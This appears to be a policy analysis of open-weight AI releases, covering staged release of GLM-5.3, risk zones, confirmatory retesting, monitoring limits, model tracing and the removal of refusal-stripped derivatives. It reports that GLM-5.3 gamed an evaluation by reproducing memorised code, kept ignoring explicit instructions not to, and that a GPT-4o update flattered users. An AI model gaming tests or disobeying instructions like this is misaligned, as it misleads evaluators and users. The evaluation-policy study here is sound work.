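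It also shows why a developer may want to release sooner than the public would like. The developer bears much of the loss from delay, while most of the harm from a release would fall on other people. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm would get the figures in the recall row and release at once.

### Marginal risk as a reason to release

Developers often defend a release by saying that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do, is small. When Thinking Machines published Inkling, it reasoned that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, and that defenders were already dealing with them. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. Models can also be compared with human skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the software flaws that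 models such as Anthropic's Mythos find, without those models.

The logic is sound. If existing models already make 90% of the harm possible, a new release adds only 200 in harm in the worked example, and releasing now scores higher, 92 to 75.2, just as it does when a recall is possible.

But those existing models probably provide much of the benefit too. If the new model also adds only a tenth of the benefit, and the loss from delaying it is a tenth as large, every figure in the original comparison shrinks tenfold. Testing first is still better, by about 5.4 to 2. Marginal risk therefore favours a quick release only when the harm shrinks more than the benefit does. A model that works much better in a neglected language but is no better at hacking meets that condition. A near copy of an existing model may not meet it, although its release also matters less.

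Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. They suggest simplified evaluation for models well below the best closed ones, and standard evaluation protocols for models level with them. Open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring. This is a sensible way to ration evaluators' time, but they acknowledge that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing ones.

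### When small additions add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.3's weights were public about ten weeks later. A developer whose model matched GLM-5.3 in September could say that it added nothing to what was already available, although the same model would have been a large step up in June.

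That developer could fairly point out that the baseline had risen, and that keeping its own model private would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer. The first company to publish a model at a new level of danger cannot use this defence, because the ability is not already available. Its decision therefore deserves the most testing.

How much a model appears to improve on its predecessor also depends on the test. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known software flaws, compared with 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours and GLM-5.2 solved 29. A developer that reported only the CyberGym scores could describe the release as a modest improvement, so developers should choose the comparison before they see the scores.

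Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, every developer can call its own contribution minor, but the risk ends up 63% higher. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether accumulated risk has changed the threshold for release.

Total risk can fall between releases as defenders repair their systems, so adding up only the increases from each release would overstate it. No single company is responsible for the total, and each has a reason to consider only the risk it adds. Developers could show the trend by comparing a new model with both the best open-weight model available today and the best one from a year earlier. A government institute would be better able to track the total across companies.

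### New access without new ability

A release can add danger even if the model has no new capabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at working with little supervision, for roughly half the cost. Security researchers worried that the model would let more criminals automate their attacks.

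For criminals, a released model's privacy may matter more than its price. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy depends on many ordinary tasks and isn't held back by any one difficult task. An AI agent that criminals can run privately could help with several of these tasks, whereas using a hosted model would put their accounts at risk. A test that measures only what the model can do would miss this difference.

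Thinking Machines considered a version of this objection when it asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that comparable downloadable models already offered as much. Hardware requirements also mean that, for now, only groups with money and technical skill can run the largest models privately.

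That limit weakens when a developer also publishes a smaller version, which is usually less capable but which more people can run. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion. Evaluators should therefore assess the smaller version separately, and compare its price, hardware needs and ease of use, as well as its scores, with those of existing models.

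### Releasing in stages

Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when the decision-maker can learn by waiting. Some facts about an AI model emerge only when people use it, so a developer that keeps the model entirely private may wait without learning them. Staged release is meant to solve this problem. The developer widens access step by step while keeping the weights on its own servers, and publishes them last or not at all.

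Thinking Machines describes several steps and says that at each one the developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in one of the steps it recommends.

In a staged release, trusted defenders get access first and can only send requests to the model. They use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer can learn from this stage what flaws the model finds in real systems and how quickly people can fix them. The developer learns little about how criminals would use the model, because the chosen users are unlikely to misuse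 it.

Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks. Their work also gives the developer evidence about how much additional training improves the model, which a request-only stage cannot provide. Fine-tuning allows more serious misuse, but the provider can still watch for it and cut off access. The evidence covers only the kinds of training that the service allows and these users try. Someone with the weights can use any method and combine changes that other people have made to the model.

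Safety researchers may also get white-box access, for example to test how easily the model's refusals can be removed. Studies of open-weight models showed how shallow refusal training is. But a few invited teams working for a few weeks will not find everything that thousands of people could find over several years.

Next, the developer gives the public hosted access with monitoring. This is the first stage where it sees misuse by people it did not choose, including combinations of requests that no evaluator thought of. But criminals who know they are being monitored may hide their aims or stay away. A month of hosted access with little detected misuse is therefore only weak evidence that the model would be safe once people can run it on their own machines.

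Özcan and colleagues suggest another option for models that are valuable to science but too dangerous to publish. Approved researchers could download the weights under security rules, much as they get access to UK Biobank's medical records. This would preserve more of the benefits of openness than any hosted service, but a single leak would have the same effect as publication.

Giving more people access increases the number who might misuse the model, so a stage is worthwhile only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The release also has to move through its stages quickly, or defenders will spend their time learning from an outdated model.

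Thinking Machines says the sequence should not lead automatically to publishing the weights, but it has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop a release, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. A developer that leaves these questions open until the last stage will have to answer them when it has the most to lose by stopping.

### The release of GLM-5.3

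Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's abilities could help defenders but also created clear risks: "We are therefore taking a staged approach to release."

According to the model card, GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking exercises to make it better at finding flaws, so the growth was only partly accidental. Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public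 reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. The licence requires a safety review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This makes some sense for a large cloud company, which could bring the model to many customers, but the requirement doesn't apply to a small criminal group. The model's download page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Downloads are not the same as users, but copies seem to spread quickly.

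Z.ai's two-week delay was better than publishing at once. It gave selected security partners time to look for flaws, and the company accepted it in a market where rivals are a few months apart. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the evaluation had finished. If no result could have extended it, defenders got a short head start, but Z.ai lost the main advantage of waiting, which is the chance to decide differently. Two weeks is also a short time to repair software and get the repairs to users.

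Z.ai could not rely on marginal risk as much as Thinking Machines did, because releasing GLM-5.3 raised the baseline for open models, at least in hacking. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 later gave the strongest performance the security firm Irregular had recorded from an openly available model.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. A company with enough expertise, data and computing power could therefore have tried to produce something similar from the GLM-5.2 weights that Z.ai published in June. This means GLM-5.3 adds slightly less to what the best-equipped attackers could do. It also suggests that the GLM-5.2 release made more capability available than the model's scores implied, which is a reason to include specialist training in pre-release tests.

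### The green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 sorts open-weight models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. This includes the risk from altered versions that other people might make.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of their effects |
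| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts access or releases in stages, for example by hosting the model while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a set limit in an area such as hacking or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues base the thresholds on how much danger a release creates and how well society can withstand the harm. The danger depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after further training. Publishing the weights makes it harder to control where the model is used and who misuses it, so the thresholds are lower for open-weight models.

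Because the framework takes society's defences into account, a model can change zone while its weights stay the same. A model that is too dangerous to publish in March might be acceptable in September if defenders have repaired the flaws it can exploit. A developer can therefore have reason to delay release until defences improve, as well as to get more test results.

The worked example shows roughly how the zones relate to the value of waiting. With its original numbers, releasing now is best when the chance of danger is below about 1.5%, which resembles the green zone. Between 1.5% and 12%, a further test is worth running, as in the yellow zone. Above 12%, the developer should keep the weights private unless it can find a better test.

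The framework sets no such percentages. It relies on a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations. This is understandable given how little anyone can measure, but it means two developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to rate it green. An outside evaluator should therefore either choose the zone or publish its own opinion beside the developer's.

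The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because its restrictions work only while the developer controls access. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release removes them. Before treating a yellow model as green, the developer needs new evidence that the risk is lower than it thought or that defences have improved; the passage of two weeks is not enough. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access, and say that Z.ai published the weights once its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. That is a weaker condition than requiring the evaluations to produce reassuring results. Z.ai also helped write the framework, so its release needs independent judgment more than most.

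### The case against waiting

Delaying a release also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. A developer that counts only the harms a release could cause will always find a reason to run another test. Hosted access during the wait reduces the loss, but not for people who need the weights themselves. If the model would have been safe to release, they lose months of use and no one is safer for it.

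Defenders may lose the most if a release is delayed or limited. After his engineers tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, expected its low cost to make it a boon for security work. Early-access programmes tend to reach organisations that the developer already knows and trusts, and may miss the small groups of volunteers who maintain much important software. Meanwhile, attackers use tools that are already public. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August used open-source AI agents.

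Much of this argument supports giving defenders wide access more than publishing weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which lets their maintainers benefit without downloading the model. But hosted access can't fully replace downloadable weights, because a provider's safeguards can block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its systems. A developer that withholds its weights should therefore offer verified defenders a version with fewer refusals.

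The most difficult objection is that rivals will publish anyway. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government imposed a restriction on American AI technology. The timing may be a coincidence, but open-weight models become more attractive as the US government and American companies tighten control of American models. Özcan and colleagues give an earlier example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and similar weapons. That July, DeepSeek's openly published R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability, although those tests did not measure the same danger.

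If an equally dangerous model is about to appear elsewhere, waiting prevents less harm. But waiting also gives up less benefit, because the rival's model would supply much of it. This is the same weakness the marginal-risk argument has, since this is that argument applied to a model that doesn't exist yet. It also depends on a forecast, which can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release because they expect the other to, both models come out early even though both developers would have preferred to wait.

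A delay can be useful even if it only postpones the spread of a model's skills. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by late August anyone could download a model with some of the same skills. The months in between gave Project Glasswing's members time to find thousands of flaws. The benefit of a delay depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders repair before it ends.

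Rivals' plans affect how long a developer should wait more than whether it should wait. If its model is no more dangerous than those already available to download and is at least as hard to misuse, a long delay achieves little. If releasing the weights would add to the risk those models already pose, the developer can launch the model as a hosted service, give defenders early access and set a date for deciding whether to release the weights. Before testing begins, it should publish which results would make it postpone that date.

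## Retesting and monitoring after the weights are public

A developer that publishes weights after a short evaluation can still find out whether the evaluation was right. The answer comes too late to change the release, but it shows evaluators which quick tests to trust next time. Governments and companies retested several open-weight models in 2026, mostly within about two months of release. Monitoring how people use a released model is much harder because most of the evidence is on private computers.

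### Designing a confirmatory evaluation

The first large trial of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca did not settle whether the approved dose worked, because it tested a different dose. A retest of an AI model can also leave the main question unanswered if nobody has specified that question beforehand. Evaluators should state on the label what would overturn the finding and when the retest is due. They should also choose a tester independent of the developer and name whoever has agreed to pay for the retest.

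In the earlier example, a model failed all 60 attempts at one hacking task, and evaluators said that it probably succeeds less than once in 20 attempts. A confirmatory evaluation could start from the same weights, add specialist training and better tools, and make 200 independent attempts. The tester would decide in advance how to interpret the number of successes.

| Successes in 200 attempts | Conclusion |
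|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The success rate is below 5%, even with the stronger methods |
| 5 to 15 | The question is still open |
| 16 or more | The success rate is above 5%, which overturns the early finding |

If the true rate were 5%, 200 attempts would produce 16 or more successes only about 4% of the time. If it were 10%, they would do so about 86% of the time. Without the middle row, a developer could call seven successes confirmation while a critic called them refutation. At AISI's estimate of $46 for one long attack with GLM-5.2, computing for the 200 attempts would cost about $9,200. Training the model and reading the transcripts would probably cost more.

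The tester should also repeat the original test unchanged, because differences in set-up can look like differences in the model. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome flaws that evaluators also used to test Kimi K3. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment, published about two weeks after CAISI finished its report, put the same model at 24%. Neither document explains the difference. It is too small to affect a release decision, but a tester who had changed the tools between the two tests might have attributed the improvement to the new tools.

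Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and confirmed that the model was working properly by reproducing two scores published by the developer, Z.ai. CAISI used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. A retest report should identify both the original file and any compressed version used in the tests.

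Fixed weights also help with leaked answers. A model may have seen a public test during training, but it cannot have learned tasks written after its release. Those tasks need to be entirely new, though. Irregular planted flaws in existing open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had rebuilt from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. Cutting off internet access does not solve this, because the code is in the weights.

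### When to test again

Evaluators should agree before release on the developments that would call for another round of testing.

Better tools are an obvious trigger for retesting. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security firm Semgrep, which measured how well AI systems find a common flaw that lets web users reach other people's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, and Semgrep has a commercial reason to show its system works. But it suggests that evaluators could easily retest GLM-5.2 by putting it inside a similar system and measuring the change.

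New training methods are another reason to retest a released model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because the two models share a base, anyone relying on the summer's tests of GLM-5.2 then had reason to doubt them. A developer that announces a large gain without changing the base model should expect questions about every earlier release built on that base.

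Derivative models are harder to use as a trigger for retesting because there are so many. Casper and colleagues describe testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, especially when each test involves further training. Evaluators could run a short screening test on derivatives that pass a set number of downloads, or that publishers advertise as having hacking skills or having had their refusals removed. They would run the full test only on a derivative that beat the original model by an agreed margin in screening.

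Evaluators should also retest the model after a credible report that criminals have used it, and on a fixed date in case nobody notices the other triggers. Retesting should end once a newer open-weight model is more dangerous in every relevant area and as easy to run, because evaluators will usually learn more by testing that one.

### What tests after release have found

The table lists assessments of Z.ai's two models, with the time between publication of the weights and publication of the results.

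| Model | Tester | Time after release | Effect on the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days | Disputed a claim about coding, and supplied missing results on hacking and safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 31 days | Supplied missing results on hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About three weeks | Agreed that the model was strong at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | About a month | Agreed about hacking, but disputed the strength of the safeguards |
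| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | About nine weeks | Agreed about hacking, and found that the model broke explicit instructions |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | About nine weeks | Agreed that hacking ability had risen sharply |

Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, compared with 75% and 87% on a well-known public coding test. The wider gap on the private test is consistent with GLM-5.2 having benefited from familiarity with public tests, but the two tests also measure different skills.

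In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how the tester asked. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

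Later tests of GLM-5.3 mostly supported Z.ai's earlier claims about the model's hacking ability. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues wrote that the model came "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They work for a competitor, but Irregular also met no refusals in its 13 attack scenarios.

None of the GLM-5.2 tests was a full confirmatory evaluation. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place and limited its capture-the-flag challenges to about one million weighted tokens. AISI made no special effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and allowed 2.5 million tokens and five attempts per task for its main comparison. Both institutes had better access than customers of a hosted service, but they mainly filled gaps in the developer's testing. The evidence still does not show what GLM-5.2 could do after a serious attempt to make it dangerous.

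The speed of publication varied widely between CAISI's tests of two DeepSeek models. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its findings on 1 May. It put the model about eight months behind the leading ones across hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). AISI later estimated a gap of five months on its short hacking tasks. The two figures can both be right because they measure different abilities, but defenders who planned around CAISI's figure would have expected three more months than AISI's estimate implied.

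The follow-up for Kimi K3 is harder to find. AISI said in July that it intended to run its standard hacking tests once the weights were public, but it gave no deadline. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot AI released the weights. The joint British and American assessment, last updated on 12 August, still describes its results as preliminary. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists no fuller CAISI assessment of the model. By 4 November Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made retesting the older model less urgent.

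### What outsiders can observe

Downloads are the easiest measure of a released model's use. Casper and colleagues put OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. But download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, and one person may download it once and share it with hundreds of others.

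Researchers can learn more from public derivatives, because publishers often say which model they started from and what they changed, and anyone can download the files and test them. But a publisher can omit the model's origin or describe the changes falsely, and hosting sites struggle to find every upload that breaks their rules. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered copy.

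Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own servers. They can monitor their customers much as the developer of a hosted model can. But each company sees only its own customers, and a criminal whose account it closes can move to another service or run the model privately.

Reports of real harm are the most direct evidence, but they are easier to connect to a model in some areas than in others. Casper and colleagues cite investigations, including work by the Internet Watch Foundation, showing that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Investigators can examine the images these models produce, but a company recovering from a ransomware attack may find no trace of the model the attackers used to plan it.

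A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose investigators can identify the model behind only one attack in 20. After 20 attacks using a particular model, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody had connected it to any of them.

Misuse of hosted models can be indirect evidence of how people misuse similar open models. If the provider of a hosted model finds criminals using it to write convincing fraud messages, people are probably trying the same thing with open models of similar ability. Tse and colleagues recommend combining this evidence with checks on public derivatives and with warnings shared between companies. These signs can reveal unexpected kinds of misuse, but they give little indication of how much misuse occurs. People who fear monitoring may avoid hosted models, so a provider's records may show nothing similar to the worst uses of an open model.

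A developer cannot tell how many private copies of a model exist, who has altered them, or whether anyone has tried and failed to use one in an attack. NIST examined the wider difficulty of monitoring AI systems in use in a March 2026 report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), which draws on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of earlier research. Tse and colleagues cite the report when they explain why models with open weights are especially hard to monitor. They add that Meta is among the developers that acknowledge how undeveloped the methods are.

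### Tracing where a model came from

Investigators who obtain a copy of a model may be able to work out its origin even if its publisher has hidden it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an altered copy still resembles its parent far more than it resembles a separately trained model. Researchers have used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models from their weights alone. Others have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

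Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping every relationship on a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer looking only for derivatives of its own model needs just one comparison per new upload. Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. Distilled models, which are trained on an older model's answers, are harder still because their weights need not resemble the older model's.

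Even an accurate test produces many false matches when investigators apply it to a large collection. Suppose a site hosts a million models, of which 2,000 descend from the one investigators are tracing. Suppose also that the test recognises 90% of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models. It would produce 1,800 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones. More than a third of the matches would be wrong, so investigators would need further evidence before accusing anyone of breaking a licence or hiding a dangerous model.

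A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer adds. One kind makes the model favour certain words, so that investigators can recognise its writing. This kind often depends on the software that chooses each word, and someone running the model privately can replace that software. Other watermarks are part of the weights. A developer can train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights.

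According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary changes to a model, such as compression, fine-tuning and merging, can make current watermarks for generated content undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights survive many attempts at removal, but distillation or a combination of attacks can defeat them. No standard test measures how long a watermark lasts under realistic sequences of changes, so nobody can give a general failure rate. Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models and found no mention of tracing methods, though some developers may use them without saying so.

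UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both can be useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving a trace. It says the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt them. Tracing would help most with people who upload altered models carelessly or want credit for them. Tracing cannot find a private copy, because investigators need either the model file or a way to send the model requests.

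### Who has reason to do the work

A developer gains little from retesting a model it has already published, and a bad result could damage its reputation. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives even to develop strong safeguards for open models. Some developers also use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage outside researchers from testing their safeguards in good faith.

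Competitors have the skills and a motive to test released models. Anthropic could afford to study GLM-5.3 closely, and finding that a free rival is dangerous may help it sell Claude. Security firms gain publicity and customers from striking results. These interests matter less if the tester publishes enough detail for doubters to repeat the test. A bigger danger is that interested parties choose which risks to test. Several have tested hacking ability because there is a market for security work. Biological risks may attract fewer testers, since a test may need specialist staff and a secure laboratory, and its results may be too sensitive to advertise.

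Government institutes can fill those gaps, but officials can withhold results, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. CAISI's budget of $15 million also has to cover tests of unreleased models, which are likely to seem more urgent. The United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods, according to Just Security. They could divide the models among themselves and agree to publish by a set date, so that no single government could delay all the results.

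Responsibility becomes less clear when someone else alters the model. Under the EU's rules, a company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become its legal provider and take on a provider's duties. This helps when a known business adapts a model for sale, but does little about an anonymous upload. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled.

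### Securing the follow-up before release

A developer has the most reason to agree to follow-up just before release, when it still wants something from others, such as an outside evaluator's report, a prominent launch on a hosting site or a government contract. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys services for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage. Such a buyer could require a plan for retesting as well as good results.

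The developer could pay for the retest in advance by leaving the money with a third party, who would give it to the tester once the results were published, whatever they were. An AI developer has fewer ways than a drug company to delay the work, because the tester can download the weights without the developer's help. The developer should still hand over the original tests and transcripts before release, since the tester needs them to repeat the first evaluation exactly.

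Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval. An equivalent rule for AI would require a signed contract, finished test tasks and completed runs on the comparison model before the developer publishes the weights. Two hundred attempts at each of ten hacking tasks would cost about $92,000 in computing at GLM-5.2's price. Even if staff and specialist training raised the total to ten times that, it would be less than 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop.

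A university group publishing a small model could not afford to keep retesting it and usually should not have to. A retesting requirement makes most sense for models that match or exceed the best existing open-weight ones in a dangerous area. Such a rule might not apply to foreign developers. A hosting site could ask them for a retesting plan before promoting a model, but they could publish the model elsewhere.

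Z.ai and Moonshot AI both release a new model every few months, which gives evaluators and hosting sites another way to press for promised retests. Before helping with a launch, they could ask what happened to the retest of the previous model. Evaluators who want early access may be reluctant to refuse their help if it wasn't done. They could more easily keep a public list of promised retests, with the deadline, funder and days overdue for each. Customers and journalists could check the list when the developer announces its next model.

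## What can be done if a released model proves dangerous

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which failed all 60 hacking attempts, succeeds in 30 of 200 when testers retest it with better tools. Its weights have been public for two months. Nobody can recall it, but developers, hosting sites, cloud companies, governments and defenders can still make misuse rarer or less damaging. Most of their options work better on casual users than on determined criminals.

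### What the developer can still do

The developer's quickest step is to stop offering the download, but even if it does so within hours, other people may already have copied the model. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

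Stopping downloads can at least slow a model's spread, as UK AISI points out, and it helps most with very large models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight, a common level of compression. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours, while a model with eight billion weights would take about five minutes.

The developer can also publish a corrected version. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But each company using an open-weight model has to decide whether to install a correction, and may first have to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing. Tse and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee companies will install it.

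Releasing a corrected version helps most when the fault harms the people running the model, such as a clinic whose model gives bad medical advice, because they have good reason to switch. Criminals who use a model to break into networks have good reason to avoid a version with weaker hacking skills. Even if 95% of users installed it, the number of attacks might barely fall, because the attackers would be among the other 5%.

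UK AISI suggests that a safer replacement can make a dangerous model obsolete sooner. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. A good replacement would draw away ordinary users and the programmers who write tools for the old model. That would take months, though, and criminals satisfied with the old model could keep using it.

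The developer has full control only over what it has not yet published. It can hold back its next model, a planned smaller version, or anything else built on the same base. This matters because several releases can share a base, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 do.

### Whether licences survive in altered copies

Some developers forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, but most choose licences that give them few restrictions to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the top 500 models had custom licences that included a use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences, which grant broad rights and do not allow restrictions on use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, according to Lawfare.

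Other licences try to bind people who modify the model. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes one that requires anyone sharing a modified version to include the same or similar restrictions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often such restrictions remain visible. They collected the records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models were derived from others. They then traced about 134,000 descendants of 1,916 models with ethical-use restrictions.

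The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one alteration such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. At that rate, only about a fifth would show one after three steps. Often the publisher of the altered copy had given no usable licence information. By the seventh step, only 9% of models had public records good enough to judge which restrictions applied.

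Licence restrictions hold up better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues found that, in packages for the programming language Python, restrictions weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off. A software package lists the packages it relies on in a machine-readable form, whereas an altered model has no such record unless its publisher writes one.

Hosting sites could make models easier to trace by requiring a licence declaration for every model and treating unknown cases as restricted. In a simulation, applying that rule to 75% of the models without licence information extended the traceable range from seven steps to about 20, although the estimate was very uncertain. A rule that only copied the parent model's licence had no effect until sites applied it to more than half of the models without licence information, because many model families had no licence to copy.

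The study measured whether people could see a restriction, not whether a court would enforce it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that if copyright does not protect a model, an open licence loses most of its force. Licences can still influence companies that want to follow the rules.

### Removing copies from hosting sites

A hosting site can remove a model within hours, which stops further downloads from that site. It can also remove altered copies that the original developer does not control. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, and in early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had its refusals removed. The uploader had advertised it for "offensive cyber".

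Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that similar models were still available in November. The same uploader offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. A different uploader offered a version of GLM-5.3 presented as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of the models.

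The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is for. Removing refusals does not prove criminal intent, since security researchers also want models that answer their questions. If sites judge purpose by an uploader's description, the uploader can change the description and keep the model. Sites could instead test what popular derivatives can do, but there are many of them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

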